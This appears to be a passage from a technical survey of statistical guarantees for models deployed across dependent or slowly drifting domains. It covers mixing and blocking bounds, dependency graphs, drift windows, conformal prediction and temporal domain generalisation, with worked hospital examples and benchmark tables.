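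Blocking is very pessimistic in this example, where we can calculate the failure probability exactly. For a continuous risk distribution, all 240 risks lie below the $\alpha$-quantile with probability $\alpha(0.8 + 0.2\alpha)^{239}$. For $\alpha = 0.9$ this is 0.7%, so the largest risk is a safe bound on the 0.9-quantile, and even on the 0.93-quantile. The guarantee from blocking is weaker because blocking discards most of the months and allows for every kind of dependence that fades at the given rate.

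The bound also holds for all predictors at once. The coupling replaces the domains rather than one predictor's risks, so the penalty does not depend on the number of predictors. The repaired version of the proof by Eastwood and colleagues then holds with $b$ in place of $m$. But it requires 16,241 independent domains for a tolerance of 0.1, and collecting them at one usable month every two years would take more than 32,000 years.

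Some published results come close. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) uses blocking to extend conformal prediction to $\beta$-mixing observations, and monthly risks could serve as the observations. *SCAN* (Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues, 2026) uses a DKW-type inequality for sequences with a weaker form of mixing, but the inequality's constant is unspecified, so we can't use it to calculate how many months are enough. *On the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem for real-valued empirical functions* (2025) gives deviation bounds and conditions under which averages converge for a whole class of functions at once.

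As with years, all of these bounds describe a typical month, not the next one. In the example, 10% of months are bad in the long run, meaning that their risk is above its 0.9-quantile. But the probability that the next month is bad is 82% after a bad month and 2% after a good one, and it takes about two years to get close to 10% in both cases. Many learning bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the test data are independent of the training data, as *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes* (2008) does for its $\beta$-mixing case. That assumption does not hold for a model deployed next month, because next month's risk depends on this month's.

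### The effective number of months

If $\phi$ is known, we can also count months by how precisely they estimate the average risk. In a first-order autoregressive sequence, each value is $\phi$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, measured from the mean, and values $k$ steps apart have correlation $\phi^k$. The hospital example has the same correlations. Adding up all the covariances gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar R) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\phi^k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}, \qquad m_{\text{eff}} \approx m\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}.$$

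For $m = 240$ and $\phi = 0.8$, the effective number is about 27. Unlike the effective number for equally correlated hospitals, it has no upper limit. Every nine additional months count as about one more independent month.

This formula, too, applies only to the mean. In the hospital example, the 240 months also count as 27 independent months for estimating the share of bad months, but they count as 47 for the test that uses the largest risk. If the risks were jointly normal with the same correlations, the months would count as about 49 for estimating the share of bad ones, because extreme values of a normal sequence cluster less than its overall correlation suggests.

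Gahtan and Bronstein use the same formula to compare temporal convolutional networks trained on artificial autoregressive sequences with different amounts of dependence. These networks predict the next value from a window of recent ones. The experiment concerns samples within a single sequence, not domains, but it shows how much the comparison depends on whether one counts raw values or effective samples. At a fixed length of 4,096, a sequence with $\phi = 0.2$ has about 2,731 effective samples and one with $\phi = 0.8$ only 455, so a comparison at equal length favours weak dependence. Gahtan and Bronstein therefore used 3,000 values at $\phi = 0.2$ and 18,000 at $\phi = 0.8$, which gives both an effective size of 2,000. The average gap between test and training error was then 0.074 for weak dependence and 0.018 for strong dependence.

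They conclude that stronger dependence can improve generalisation once the amount of information is equal. The evidence is weaker than they report. Each average comes from 12 runs, and the stated standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.036 imply a p-value just under 0.05, not below 0.001. More importantly, sequences with equal information about the mean can differ in how much information they contain about how to predict the next value. Each step of an autoregressive sequence adds fresh noise, so how precisely $\phi$ can be learned depends mostly on the raw length. Ordinary regression would estimate $\phi$ with a standard error of about 0.018 from the short sequence and 0.0045 from the long one. The strongly dependent sequence, which was the longer one, therefore had an advantage in the task the networks had to learn.

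Their theoretical bound uses a third count, the number of usable samples left after blocking. At $\phi = 0.8$, this is about 230 out of 18,000, far fewer than the 2,000 effective samples, and the resulting bounds are orders of magnitude above the measured gaps.

### Why mixing rates are hard to estimate

Computing the blocking penalty requires a value for $\beta(s)$, which users rarely have. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) criticised learning theory for relying on known mixing coefficients when nobody tested the mixing assumptions or had a way to estimate the rates.

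Even a user who knows the form of the dependence may be unable to estimate the penalty precisely. Suppose we know that $\beta(k) = \phi^k$ and can see exactly when the hospital changes. From 240 months of data, we could still estimate $\phi$ only to within about 0.05. The penalty for ten months spaced 24 apart depends on $\phi^{24}$, so if $\phi$ could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, the penalty could be anywhere from 0.9% to 18%.

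Without a known form, the estimate has to cover every future event and every possible past. *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) makes this manageable by assuming a finite memory and letting its length grow with the data. *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* (Grünewälder and Khaleghi, 2024) obtains an error rate for sequences in which only the present state affects the future. In the easiest case, with finitely many states, the expected error is of order $\log(m)/\sqrt m$. At $m = 240$ this is 0.35 times an unknown constant, but keeping the penalty for ten months below 0.05 requires knowing that $\beta(24)$ is below 0.006.

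More general estimators have guarantees only in the limit of infinite data. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives estimators of $\beta$-mixing that converge to the right value for any stationary ergodic process (roughly, one whose long-run averages settle at their expected values). *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) extends this to the sum of the coefficients of a stricter kind of mixing, which is harder to estimate because it depends on the worst possible past instead of the average one, and the worst past may be very rare. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a user can't work out from it how far off an estimate from 240 months might be. No estimator can detect dependence that outlasts the record. For example, if hospital funding rules last thirty years, twenty years of data may contain no change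 in them.

### Domains in known groups

It is often easier to know which domains could influence one another than to know how strongly. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) gives this as the main reason for using dependency graphs. Each domain is a point in the graph, and an edge joins domains that may depend on each other. Any two sets of domains with no edge between them must be independent.

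To use the graph, divide the domains into sets that contain no edges. The smallest possible number of such sets is the chromatic number. The fractional chromatic number $\chi_f$ is never larger, because it allows a domain to be split between several sets in fractions that add up to 1. Each set contains only independent domains, so ordinary inequalities apply within it. Combining the sets gives Janson's inequality, which for values between 0 and 1 with average $\bar X$ states that

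$$\Pr\big(\bar X - \mathbb{E}\bar X \ge \eta\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\eta^2}{\chi_f}\right).$$

The exponent is the one for independent domains divided by $\chi_f$, so $m/\chi_f$ replaces the number of independent domains. $\chi_f$ is hard to calculate for a large, irregular graph, but it is at most one plus the largest number of edges at any vertex.

A quantile bound for one fixed predictor follows in a single step. This is again a derivation, not a published theorem. The measured $\alpha$-quantile can fall below the true $(\alpha-\eta)$-quantile only if the measured share of hospitals with risks below that true quantile exceeds the true share by at least $\eta$. Janson's inequality directly bounds the probability of this.

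If 100 hospitals belong to 20 ownership groups of five, and different groups are independent, the graph joins all hospitals within each group. We can form five sets with one hospital from each group, so $\chi_f = 5$ and the 100 hospitals count as 20 independent ones. At 95% confidence, the measured 0.9-quantile bounds the risk in at least 62% of new hospitals, compared with 78% for 100 independent hospitals. We need 29 groups for the largest measured risk to bound the 0.9-quantile, however many hospitals each group contains. The guarantee applies only to hospitals from new groups, since a hospital whose owner is already in the sample is not independent of it.

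A graph doesn't show how strong the dependence is, so the bound must allow for the case where all hospitals in a group have the same risk. If the correlation within groups were only 0.3, the hundred hospitals would count as about 45 independent ones for estimating the average risk. Drawing the graph takes only a list of owners, but using this higher figure also requires knowing the correlation.

The formula gives a much worse result when groups are unequal in size. Of the 21 GlobalWheat test sessions, 11 come from one of the five institutes. If sessions at the same institute may depend on one another, $\chi_f = 11$, so the 21 sessions count as fewer than two independent sessions. Choosing one session per institute gives five independent sessions. The user must choose them before seeing the results, or the choice could bias those results.

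Leaving out an edge between two domains is a strong assumption of independence. If all 100 hospitals use record software from one supplier, and a fault in it could affect all of them, the graph must join every pair, and the hospitals count as one domain.

Time fits the same form if dependence ends completely after a known gap. If months at least 12 apart are independent, we can put all Januaries in one set, all Februaries in another, and so on. This gives $\chi_f = 12$, so 240 months count as 20 independent months, without penalty. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) covers both dependency graphs and $\beta$-mixing sequences. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) combines the two ideas by letting dependence fade with distance in a graph. Its sets may contain domains that still depend on each other slightly, as long as they are more than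 a chosen distance apart.

### Learning from dependent tasks

Lifelong learning is a closely related problem in which each domain is a task and the learner uses past tasks to prepare for new ones. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, assume that tasks are i.i.d. draws from a task environment, which corresponds to $Q$. PAC-Bayes theory studies randomised predictors. The learner chooses a prior distribution over predictors before seeing a task's data and a posterior afterwards, and the bound grows with the difference between them. Pentina and Lampert let the learner use past tasks to choose the prior.

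In their bound, the average loss on new tasks exceeds the average training loss on past ones by at most the sum of several terms. The term for having seen only $m$ tasks is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(K + \frac18 + \ln\frac2\delta\right),$$

where $K$ measures how far the learner's beliefs about good priors have moved from their starting point. More data per task does not shrink this term. Even with $K = 0$, reducing it to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 1,455 tasks.

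Unlike domain generalisation, this setting supplies labelled data from the new task. The theorem also allows a learner that ignores those data, so it applies to a new domain with no labels. But it bounds only the average risk, not a quantile.

Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, keep the task environment fixed but allow tasks to depend on one another. Their example is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where games with the same player are related. They build a dependency graph of the tasks and divide it into $k$ sets of independent ones. With $w$ as the total weight of the sets, which is $\chi_f$ at best, the term becomes

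$$\sqrt{\frac{w}{m}}\left(K + \frac18 + \ln\frac2\delta + \ln k\right).$$

For 100 tasks in groups of five, it is at least 1.2, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 14,700 tasks, or 2,900 groups. Pentina and Lampert leave out the graph's edge between two tasks whenever those tasks are independent. This condition is slightly too weak, because the proof needs whole sets of tasks to be independent, and three tasks can be independent in every pair but dependent as a trio. Zhang and Amini's definition of the graph avoids this problem, and ownership groups that are fully independent of one another satisfy their definition.

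In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, a referee questioned how useful the result for dependent tasks was without an experiment, and pointed out that other PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter. Pentina and Lampert answered that they chose this form of bound partly to keep it comparable with their 2014 bound. They mentioned speech recognition as a practical case, where the people using the software at any moment are not a random sample of time zones.

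Most of the newer work allows dependence somewhere other than between tasks. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only its reward. The tasks are still i.i.d., but their datasets depend on one another because the learner's choices draw on earlier tasks. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) allows mixing within each task. This dependence raises the minimum amount of data the theorem requires, but above that minimum it changes the error bound only by a constant factor. The penalty for dependence between tasks may not be as small, because there may be only a few dozen tasks, each with thousands of samples.

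Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, model dependence between tasks. They assume that one unknown predictor is correct for every task, up to noise, and that each input in a later task is a transformation of the corresponding inputs in earlier ones. For example, each task could be a year, with test results from the same patients as inputs. One patient's results may be strongly dependent across years, but different patients are independent. With suitable weights on the tasks, the error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the total amount of stored data. This relies on the independence between patients, and the shared predictor removes the risk that the correct answer for a given input changes from one year to the next.

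## Guarantees when the domain distribution drifts slowly

The settings with fading dependence and known groups keep $Q$ fixed. But $Q$ is unlikely to stay the same over a decade, because hospitals buy new scanners and populations age. A weaker assumption is that little changes from one step to the next. This could describe many hospitals that report each year and are drawn from a slowly changing distribution $Q_t$, or a single hospital whose patients and equipment change gradually. *Non-stationary Domain Generalization* (Pham, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) studies sequences of the second kind, in which a mapping turns each domain into the next. The two cases require very different numbers of domains.

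### A window of recent domains

Suppose first that a separate domain arrives at each step, drawn independently from the current $Q_t$. For a predictor fixed in advance, let $F_t$ be the distribution function of its risk at step $t$, and suppose that $F_t$ and $F_{t+1}$ differ by at most $\Delta$ at every risk level. If $\Delta = 0.01$, the share of domains with risk below any given level changes by at most one percentage point per step.

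To bound the risk in the next domain, take the last $w$ domains. The curve from $i$ steps before the next domain is within $i\Delta$ of the next domain's curve, so the average of the $w$ curves is within

$$\frac{\Delta(1 + 2 + \dots + w)}{w} = \frac{\Delta(w+1)}{2}.$$

Adding the DKW error for $w$ independent domains gives a total error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2w}} + \frac{\Delta(w+1)}{2}.$$

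A longer window shrinks the sampling error and increases the drift error. The sum is smallest near $w = \big(\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}\,/\Delta\big)^{2/3}$. At 95% confidence this gives:

| Δ per domain | Best window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total | Same error as this many i.i.d. domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | 0.266 | 0.135 | 0.40 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 123 | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.18 | 54 |
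| 0.0001 | 569 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 0.09 | 253 |

At $\Delta = 0.01$, the measured 0.9-quantile therefore bounds the risk in only about half of the domains that could come next.

The calculation uses the DKW constant for identically distributed draws, and that constant may not hold here. *Welfare Distribution in Two-sided Random Matching Markets* (2023) has a version for independent, nearly identically distributed draws with a failure probability of $4e^{-2w\eta^2/9}$. Using that version would raise the error at $\Delta = 0.01$ from 0.40 to 0.88. But a bound on a single quantile needs only Hoeffding's inequality at one risk level, which allows the draws to have different distributions. This gives one-sided errors of 0.37 at $\Delta = 0.01$ and 0.17 at $\Delta = 0.001$.

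The certificate based on the largest risk does better when drift is very slow. It fails only if all $w$ risks lie below the next domain's $\alpha$-quantile, which has probability at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{w} \min(1,\ \alpha + i\Delta).$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, this falls below 5% at $w = 35$, compared with $w = 29$ without drift. At $\Delta = 0.01$ it never falls below 63%, because domains ten or more steps back might all have had risks below the new quantile. The 0.9-quantile can be certified only if $\Delta$ is below about 0.0017.

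Collecting more domains in each step tightens the bound without adding drift, since $\Delta$ is the change per step. With $k$ domains per step, $kw$ replaces $w$ under the square root. Suppose the risk distribution moves by up to 0.05 a year. With 50 hospitals a year, the best window is two years and the two-sided error is 0.21. With 500 hospitals a year, the best window is the latest year alone and the error is 0.11. Even with unlimited hospitals, the bound cannot go below 0.05, because the distribution can move by that much between the latest year and the next.

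### Why older domains cannot lower the floor

The following example shows a limit that no method can beat, even if it extracts information from the older domains that a window discards.

Consider two scenarios in which 10% of domains were bad from the start of the records until ten domains ago. In the first, the share stays at 10%. In the second, it then rises by one percentage point per domain, reaching 20% for the latest domain and 21% for the next. The older domains have the same distribution in both scenarios, so they can't distinguish between them. The last ten domains provide only weak evidence, because the probability of any outcome differs between the scenarios by at most 0.28. This limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) by a function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

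Any method that reports an upper limit on the next domain's chance of being bad, and is right with probability 95% in both scenarios, must report at least 21% with probability 0.95 in the rising scenario. It must then report at least 21% in the constant scenario with probability at least $0.95 - 0.28 = 0.67$. So even if nothing has changed and the record is infinitely long, the limit is usually more than twice the true share.

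At $\Delta = 0.001$, the same argument works with a rise that began 46 domains ago, and the reported limit must usually be at least 14.7%. In general, the evidence of a steady rise from $k$ recent domains grows as $k^3\Delta^2$. The rise is therefore hard to detect for about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ domains, during which the share can move by about $\Delta^{1/3}$.

### The cube-root rate

This $\Delta^{1/3}$ is a classical result about learning from single examples, with each domain here playing the part of one example. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace the theory back to Helmbold and Long in 1991 and Bartlett in 1992. The learner gets one labelled example per step, and consecutive distributions differ by at most $\Delta$ in total variation distance. For a class of classifiers with VC dimension $V$, training on the last $w$ examples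 has a statistical error of order $\sqrt{V/w}$ and a drift error of order $w\Delta$. Balancing them gives

$$w \sim V^{1/3}\Delta^{-2/3}, \qquad \text{error} \sim (V\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

Mazzetto and Upfal credit this rate to Long (1998) and note that it is tight. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (2015) extends the result to general losses, using the same window and obtaining the same rate for the average excess loss over a long run.

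Because of the cube root, halving the error requires drift that is eight times slower. In the window calculation for one fixed predictor, an error of 0.1 requires $\Delta$ to be at most 0.00016 per domain and about 415 recent domains. If the predictor is chosen on the same domains, the drift must be slower still, because a measure of the predictor class's complexity then multiplies $\Delta$.

A faster rate is possible when some classifier in the class is exactly right at every step, even if that classifier changes over time. According to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015), Long showed that an error of $\epsilon$ is then achievable with a drift of order $\epsilon^2/V$, so a drift of $\Delta$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{V\Delta}$. For $V = 10$ and $\Delta = 10^{-5}$, this is 0.01, compared with 0.046 at the slower rate, ignoring constants. The rate improves because the statistical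 error shrinks as $1/w$ instead of $1/\sqrt w$, as it does for i.i.d. domains when one predictor works everywhere.

*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies linear classifiers when random noise flips some labels, with a probability that can vary between inputs. Its efficient algorithm uses windows of about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ examples, and its average regret is again of order $\Delta^{1/3}$ for a fixed margin between the classes.

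### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

All these windows depend on $\Delta$, which users rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal solved the open problem of choosing the window from the data alone. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. At each stage it compares the estimates from the last $r$ and the last $2r$ examples. If they differ by more than sampling noise could explain, the distribution must have moved, and the algorithm stops at $r$. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window.

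The constants matter a great deal when the examples are domains. Suppose we use the algorithm to estimate, for one predictor and at 95% confidence, the share of domains with risk below a fixed level. The two estimates can differ by at most 0.5, because the shorter window makes up half of the longer one. The published stopping threshold stays above 0.5 until $r$ reaches 2,048, so with 243 domains the algorithm would always return a window of 128, however fast the distribution drifted.

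*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recovers a similar guarantee with wavelets, which split a sequence into averages and differences at several time scales. The method sets small coefficients to zero, shrinks the others and reconstructs the latest value. More elaborate wavelets can represent a smooth trend with a few coefficients, so the method doesn't necessarily have to discard old data when there is a steady trend. However, the factor in front of the bound is about 110 for 256 observations at 95% confidence, which makes it useful for comparing methods but not for certifying a model.

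Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use an adaptive window over past periods to estimate a finished model's current error, which is the task closest to the held-out route. They also choose between models by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament.

Adaptive windows can improve an estimate, but a certificate still needs the assumption about $\Delta$. Mazzetto and Upfal's error bound contains the unknown drift, so the user learns which window to use but not how large the error is. This is unavoidable because, as in the two scenarios above, a rise too recent to show in the data could be of any size if nothing limits the steps.

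### One domain that changes slowly

A single hospital that changes gradually needs no population of hospitals at all. Let $P_t$ be its data distribution in month $t$. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$R^{t+1}(f) - R^t(f) = \int \ell\, dP_{t+1} - \int \ell\, dP_t \;\le\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_t, P_{t+1}),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. The worst case is a loss of 1 on everything that becomes more common and 0 on everything else.

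One recent domain is therefore enough if we know a limit on how far the distribution has moved since then. Suppose a frozen model was wrong on 12% of 1,000 independent labelled patients last month, and this month's distribution is within 0.03 of last month's. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.039 at 95% confidence, so this month's error rate is at most 0.19. This guarantee applies to this particular month, not to a share of possible months. Without new labels, the allowance for drift accumulates and could reach 0.36 after a year.

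If the hospital labels only 50 patients a month, the window trade-off applies again within the domain. The total margin is 0.20 with one month of data and 0.16 with three, but adding older months makes it larger again.

The limit is hard to justify. Total variation distance counts every change, including irrelevant ones. If a software update puts a new version number on every scan, the distance becomes 1 even though the model's predictions may not change. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (2012) uses a finer measure called discrepancy, which counts only differences that affect the losses of the predictors under consideration. For a single predictor, however, the discrepancy is the change in its risk, so assuming it is small means assuming the conclusion. Total variation distance is cruder, but a hospital may have independent reasons to believe it is small,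 such as unchanged equipment and referral rules. A hospital that occasionally replaces everything at once, as in the example of fading dependence, has no useful limit. Estimating typical step sizes from past transitions requires an assumption about how transitions behave.

### Weighted conformal prediction

The rank argument for exchangeable domains also has a version for drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past observation a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 and the unseen one a weight of 1. They then take a weighted quantile of the past errors, with an infinite error standing in for the unseen one. For a target failure rate $\gamma$, the interval covers the new observation with probability at least

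$$1 - \gamma - \frac{\sum_i v_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^{i})}{1 + \sum_i v_i},$$

where $Z$ is the whole sequence and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with observation $i$ and the new one swapped. If nobody could detect the swap, coverage would be at least $1-\gamma$, and the distance measures how detectable it is. The theorem makes no assumption about the data, but it says little if the distances are large. For exchangeable data they are zero, so the weights then cost no coverage, although they can widen the intervals.

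To apply this to separate domains, let the observations be the risks of a fixed predictor. Suppose the risks are independent and their distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per step in total variation distance. The swap distance is then at most twice the distance between the two distributions. If the last $w$ domains have weight 1 and all others 0, the largest of the $w$ risks fails to bound the next one with probability at most

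$$\frac{1}{w+1} + \varepsilon w.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best choice is nine domains, which gives a guarantee of 81%, compared with 90% if the domains were exchangeable. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best choice is 31 domains, which gives 93.8%. Both are marginal guarantees.

Barber and colleagues mostly use weights that shrink by a factor $\rho$ with each step into the past, for which the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With a smaller $\rho$, old data lose weight faster, but the infinite error gets more weight. On a long record that weight is $1-\rho$, so the interval is infinite for any target failure rate below $1-\rho$. After a sudden change $k$ steps ago, the loss of coverage is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.99$, this bound is 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. The user must fix the weights in advance. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of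 how the data change is enough to choose sensible weights, but a numerical guarantee still requires a value for $\varepsilon$.

The experiments used individual observations, not domains. In one simulation, the coefficients of a linear relation moved steadily over 2,000 steps. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8% of new observations and the weighted version with $\rho = 0.99$ covered 88.8%. Weighting recent data more heavily in the regression as well raised coverage to 90.7% and made the intervals narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction. Consecutive distributions are about 0.0005 apart, so the theorem guarantees coverage of roughly 80%, which is pessimistic but still useful.

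On Australian electricity data, weighting the conformal step raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. The unweighted method covered 89.9% after the data were randomly shuffled, so its shortfall came from the time order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this approach to control expected losses other than the failure to cover.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid distances altogether by correcting errors as they occur. The method uses a working failure rate $\gamma_t$ to set each interval. Once the outcome is known, it updates

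$$\gamma_{t+1} = \gamma_t + s\,(\gamma - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the step size. A miss makes the next interval more cautious and a success makes it slightly less so. For any sequence whatsoever, the share of misses over $T$ steps satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \gamma\right| \le \frac{\max(\gamma_1, 1-\gamma_1) + s}{sT}.$$

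The proof is simple arithmetic. When $\gamma_t$ falls below 0, the method outputs an infinite interval, which cannot miss, so $\gamma_t$ rises again. When $\gamma_t$ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so $\gamma_t$ falls. $\gamma_t$ therefore stays between $-s$ and $1+s$, and adding up the updates gives the bound.

Gibbs and Candès used $s = 0.005$ to predict stock volatility from daily prices. Over two-year periods, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent. This held even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the non-adaptive method failed.

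Domains usually arrive far more slowly than trading days. With $\gamma = \gamma_1 = 0.1$ and the same step size, the bound is $181/T$. If a hospital used the method to predict an upper limit on its model's risk each month, the miss rate after 20 years could still be up to 75 percentage points from the target under this bound. The bound would take about 300 years to fall to five points. A step size of 0.05 reduces the 20-year bound to eight points, but the predicted limits then fluctuate more from month to month.

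A method can also achieve the correct long-run frequency while making useless predictions. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that it can do this by alternating, in the right proportion, between sets that contain everything and sets that contain nothing. For monthly risks with a 90% target, this means predicting "at most 1" in nine months out of ten and an impossible negative limit in the tenth.

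They therefore add up the gaps at each step between the target and the probability of coverage given the past. If the distribution of errors moves by $\Delta$ per step, the best achievable average gap is of order $\Delta^{1/3} + 1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, so the cube-root floor holds here too. Their algorithm reaches this rate without knowing $\Delta$, by restarting when recent coverage is too far from the target. The algorithm assumes independent observations. With the thresholds in their theorem and a 90% target, it could not detect even a total failure of coverage within the first 17,000 observations.

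*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter stretches of time. An earlier result of this kind by Gibbs and Candès required a known drift size, a hidden Markov model and a predictor that is never refitted. The newer result requires none of these, but converting its bound into a bound on coverage still requires the probability of coverage to change smoothly with the working failure rate.

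Enforcing long-run control can increase coverage gaps even when the data never drift. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) considers methods that must keep the miss rate within a constant times $T^{-b}$ of the target on every possible sequence. On i.i.d. data, the smallest sum of coverage gaps these methods can achieve is of order $T^{\max(1/2,\,b)}$. Ordinary split conformal prediction already has a sum of order $\sqrt T$, so the requirement worsens the rate only when $b > 1/2$.

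Beyond that point, the long-run requirement conflicts with chance. A perfectly calibrated 90% limit misses 24 times in 240 months on average, with a standard deviation of nearly five, so a method that must stay closer to 24 has to deliberately set some limits too high or too low. Adaptive conformal inference does this more than necessary, with gaps that sum to order $T^{(1+b)/2}$ for $b$ between 0 and 1. At $b = 1/2$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the average gap per step is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for the best method, ignoring constants. Gui and colleagues achieve the better rate by using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the long-run requirement would otherwise fail.

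## Predicting the next domain from the sequence of past ones

A limit on drift restricts how far the next domain can move, but not in which direction. If past steps follow a pattern, a learner can extrapolate it and allow only for deviations from the pattern, which may be much smaller than the drift itself. Temporal domain generalisation aims to do this. The training domains come in time order, and the learner has to produce a predictor for a later domain without any data from it.

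### A boundary that rotates

A standard test, rotating 2-Moons, has two crescent-shaped classes of points in the plane. The points rotate by another 18° with each new domain. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Spectral Dynamics for Temporal Domain Generalization*, train on nine domains and test on the tenth.

In a simpler version that can be worked out exactly, the points are spread evenly over a disc and a straight line through its centre separates the classes. An arrow perpendicular to the line, pointing to the positive class, has an angle of 0° in the first domain, 18° in the second and 144° in the ninth. A classifier whose arrow is off by $\varphi$ degrees mislabels a fraction $\varphi/180$ of the points.

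| Method | Angle of the arrow | Error in the tenth domain (162°) |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all nine domains | 72° | 50% |
| Line from the latest domain | 144° | 10% |
| Latest line plus one more step of 18° | 162° | 0% |

The pooled line lags by five steps because 72° is the middle of the training range. On the real 2-Moons data, the errors were 22.4% for pooled training, 14.9% for training on the latest domain and 1.0% for the best forecasting method.

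Consecutive domains in the disc version are 0.1 apart in total variation distance. If we know only that the distance is at most 0.1, a line that classifies the latest domain perfectly could still misclassify up to 10% of the next.

Knowing the law of change also makes old domains useful again. Suppose the learner's estimate of each angle has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. Repeating the last observed step gives a forecast with a standard deviation of $2.2s$, which is worse than keeping the latest line if the true step is smaller than $2s$. Fitting a straight line to all nine angles reduces the forecast's standard deviation to $0.73s$. Using only a window of recent domains would discard most of the information that makes this possible.

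### Matching neighbouring domains

Pham and colleagues call the rule that turns each domain into the next a "mechanism". Their 2024 algorithm, AIRL, trains an encoder that turns inputs into representations. For each label, training pushes the covariances of the representations to match between consecutive domains, but it does not require the representations to match across the whole sequence. A recurrent network predicts the next classifier's weights from those of past classifiers.

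Their theorem covers $m$ past and $K$ future domains with $n$ samples each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average future error is at most

$$\hat E_{\text{past}} + 5\sqrt2\,C\,D_{\text{past}} + \Phi_D + 2\sqrt2\,C\,\Phi_E + \frac{6B}{\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln((m+K)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat E_{\text{past}}$ is the training error on versions of the past domains that the learned mechanism generates, $C$ the largest possible loss and $B$ a measure of model complexity. $D_{\text{past}}$ is the average distance between each past domain and the mechanism's prediction of it from its predecessor. (The factor $2\sqrt2\,C$ probably belongs to $\Phi_D$, because $\Phi_E$ is already in units of loss.)

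$\Phi_D$ is the largest amount by which any mechanism in the class considered predicts future domains less accurately than past ones. $\Phi_E$ is the corresponding gap in classification error. Both depend on unseen future domains, so a user can't calculate them. The number of past domains, $m$, appears explicitly only in the logarithm, where a larger $m$ makes the bound slightly worse.

For $K > 1$, the theorem also requires data the learner doesn't have, because its model for the second future domain is fitted to a transformed version of data from the first. AIRL avoids this by running its classifier network forward, but the theorem does not cover that procedure.

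Pham and colleagues tested AIRL on the five domains that follow the training period, and repeated the test as the training period grew. Circle and Circle-Hard are artificial datasets. RMNIST contains rotated handwritten digits, Yearbook contains American school portraits from 1930 to 2013, and CLEAR contains photographs that span a decade. The table gives average accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain training | Latest domain only | Best of four earlier temporal methods | AIRL |
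|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 89.6% | 76.6% | 91.8% | 92.3% |
| Circle-Hard | 66.9% | 58.1% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| RMNIST | 56.6% | 37.5% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| Yearbook | 90.8% | 77.1% | 92.1% | 93.1% |
| CLEAR | 69.0% | 57.0% | 70.1% | 73.0% |

The fourth column overstates how well any single earlier method did across the datasets, because the best method varied by dataset. On CLEAR, three of the four did worse than plain training, though one of those three failed to converge on the image data. Training on the latest domain alone did worst of all these options on every dataset, presumably because it discards so much data.

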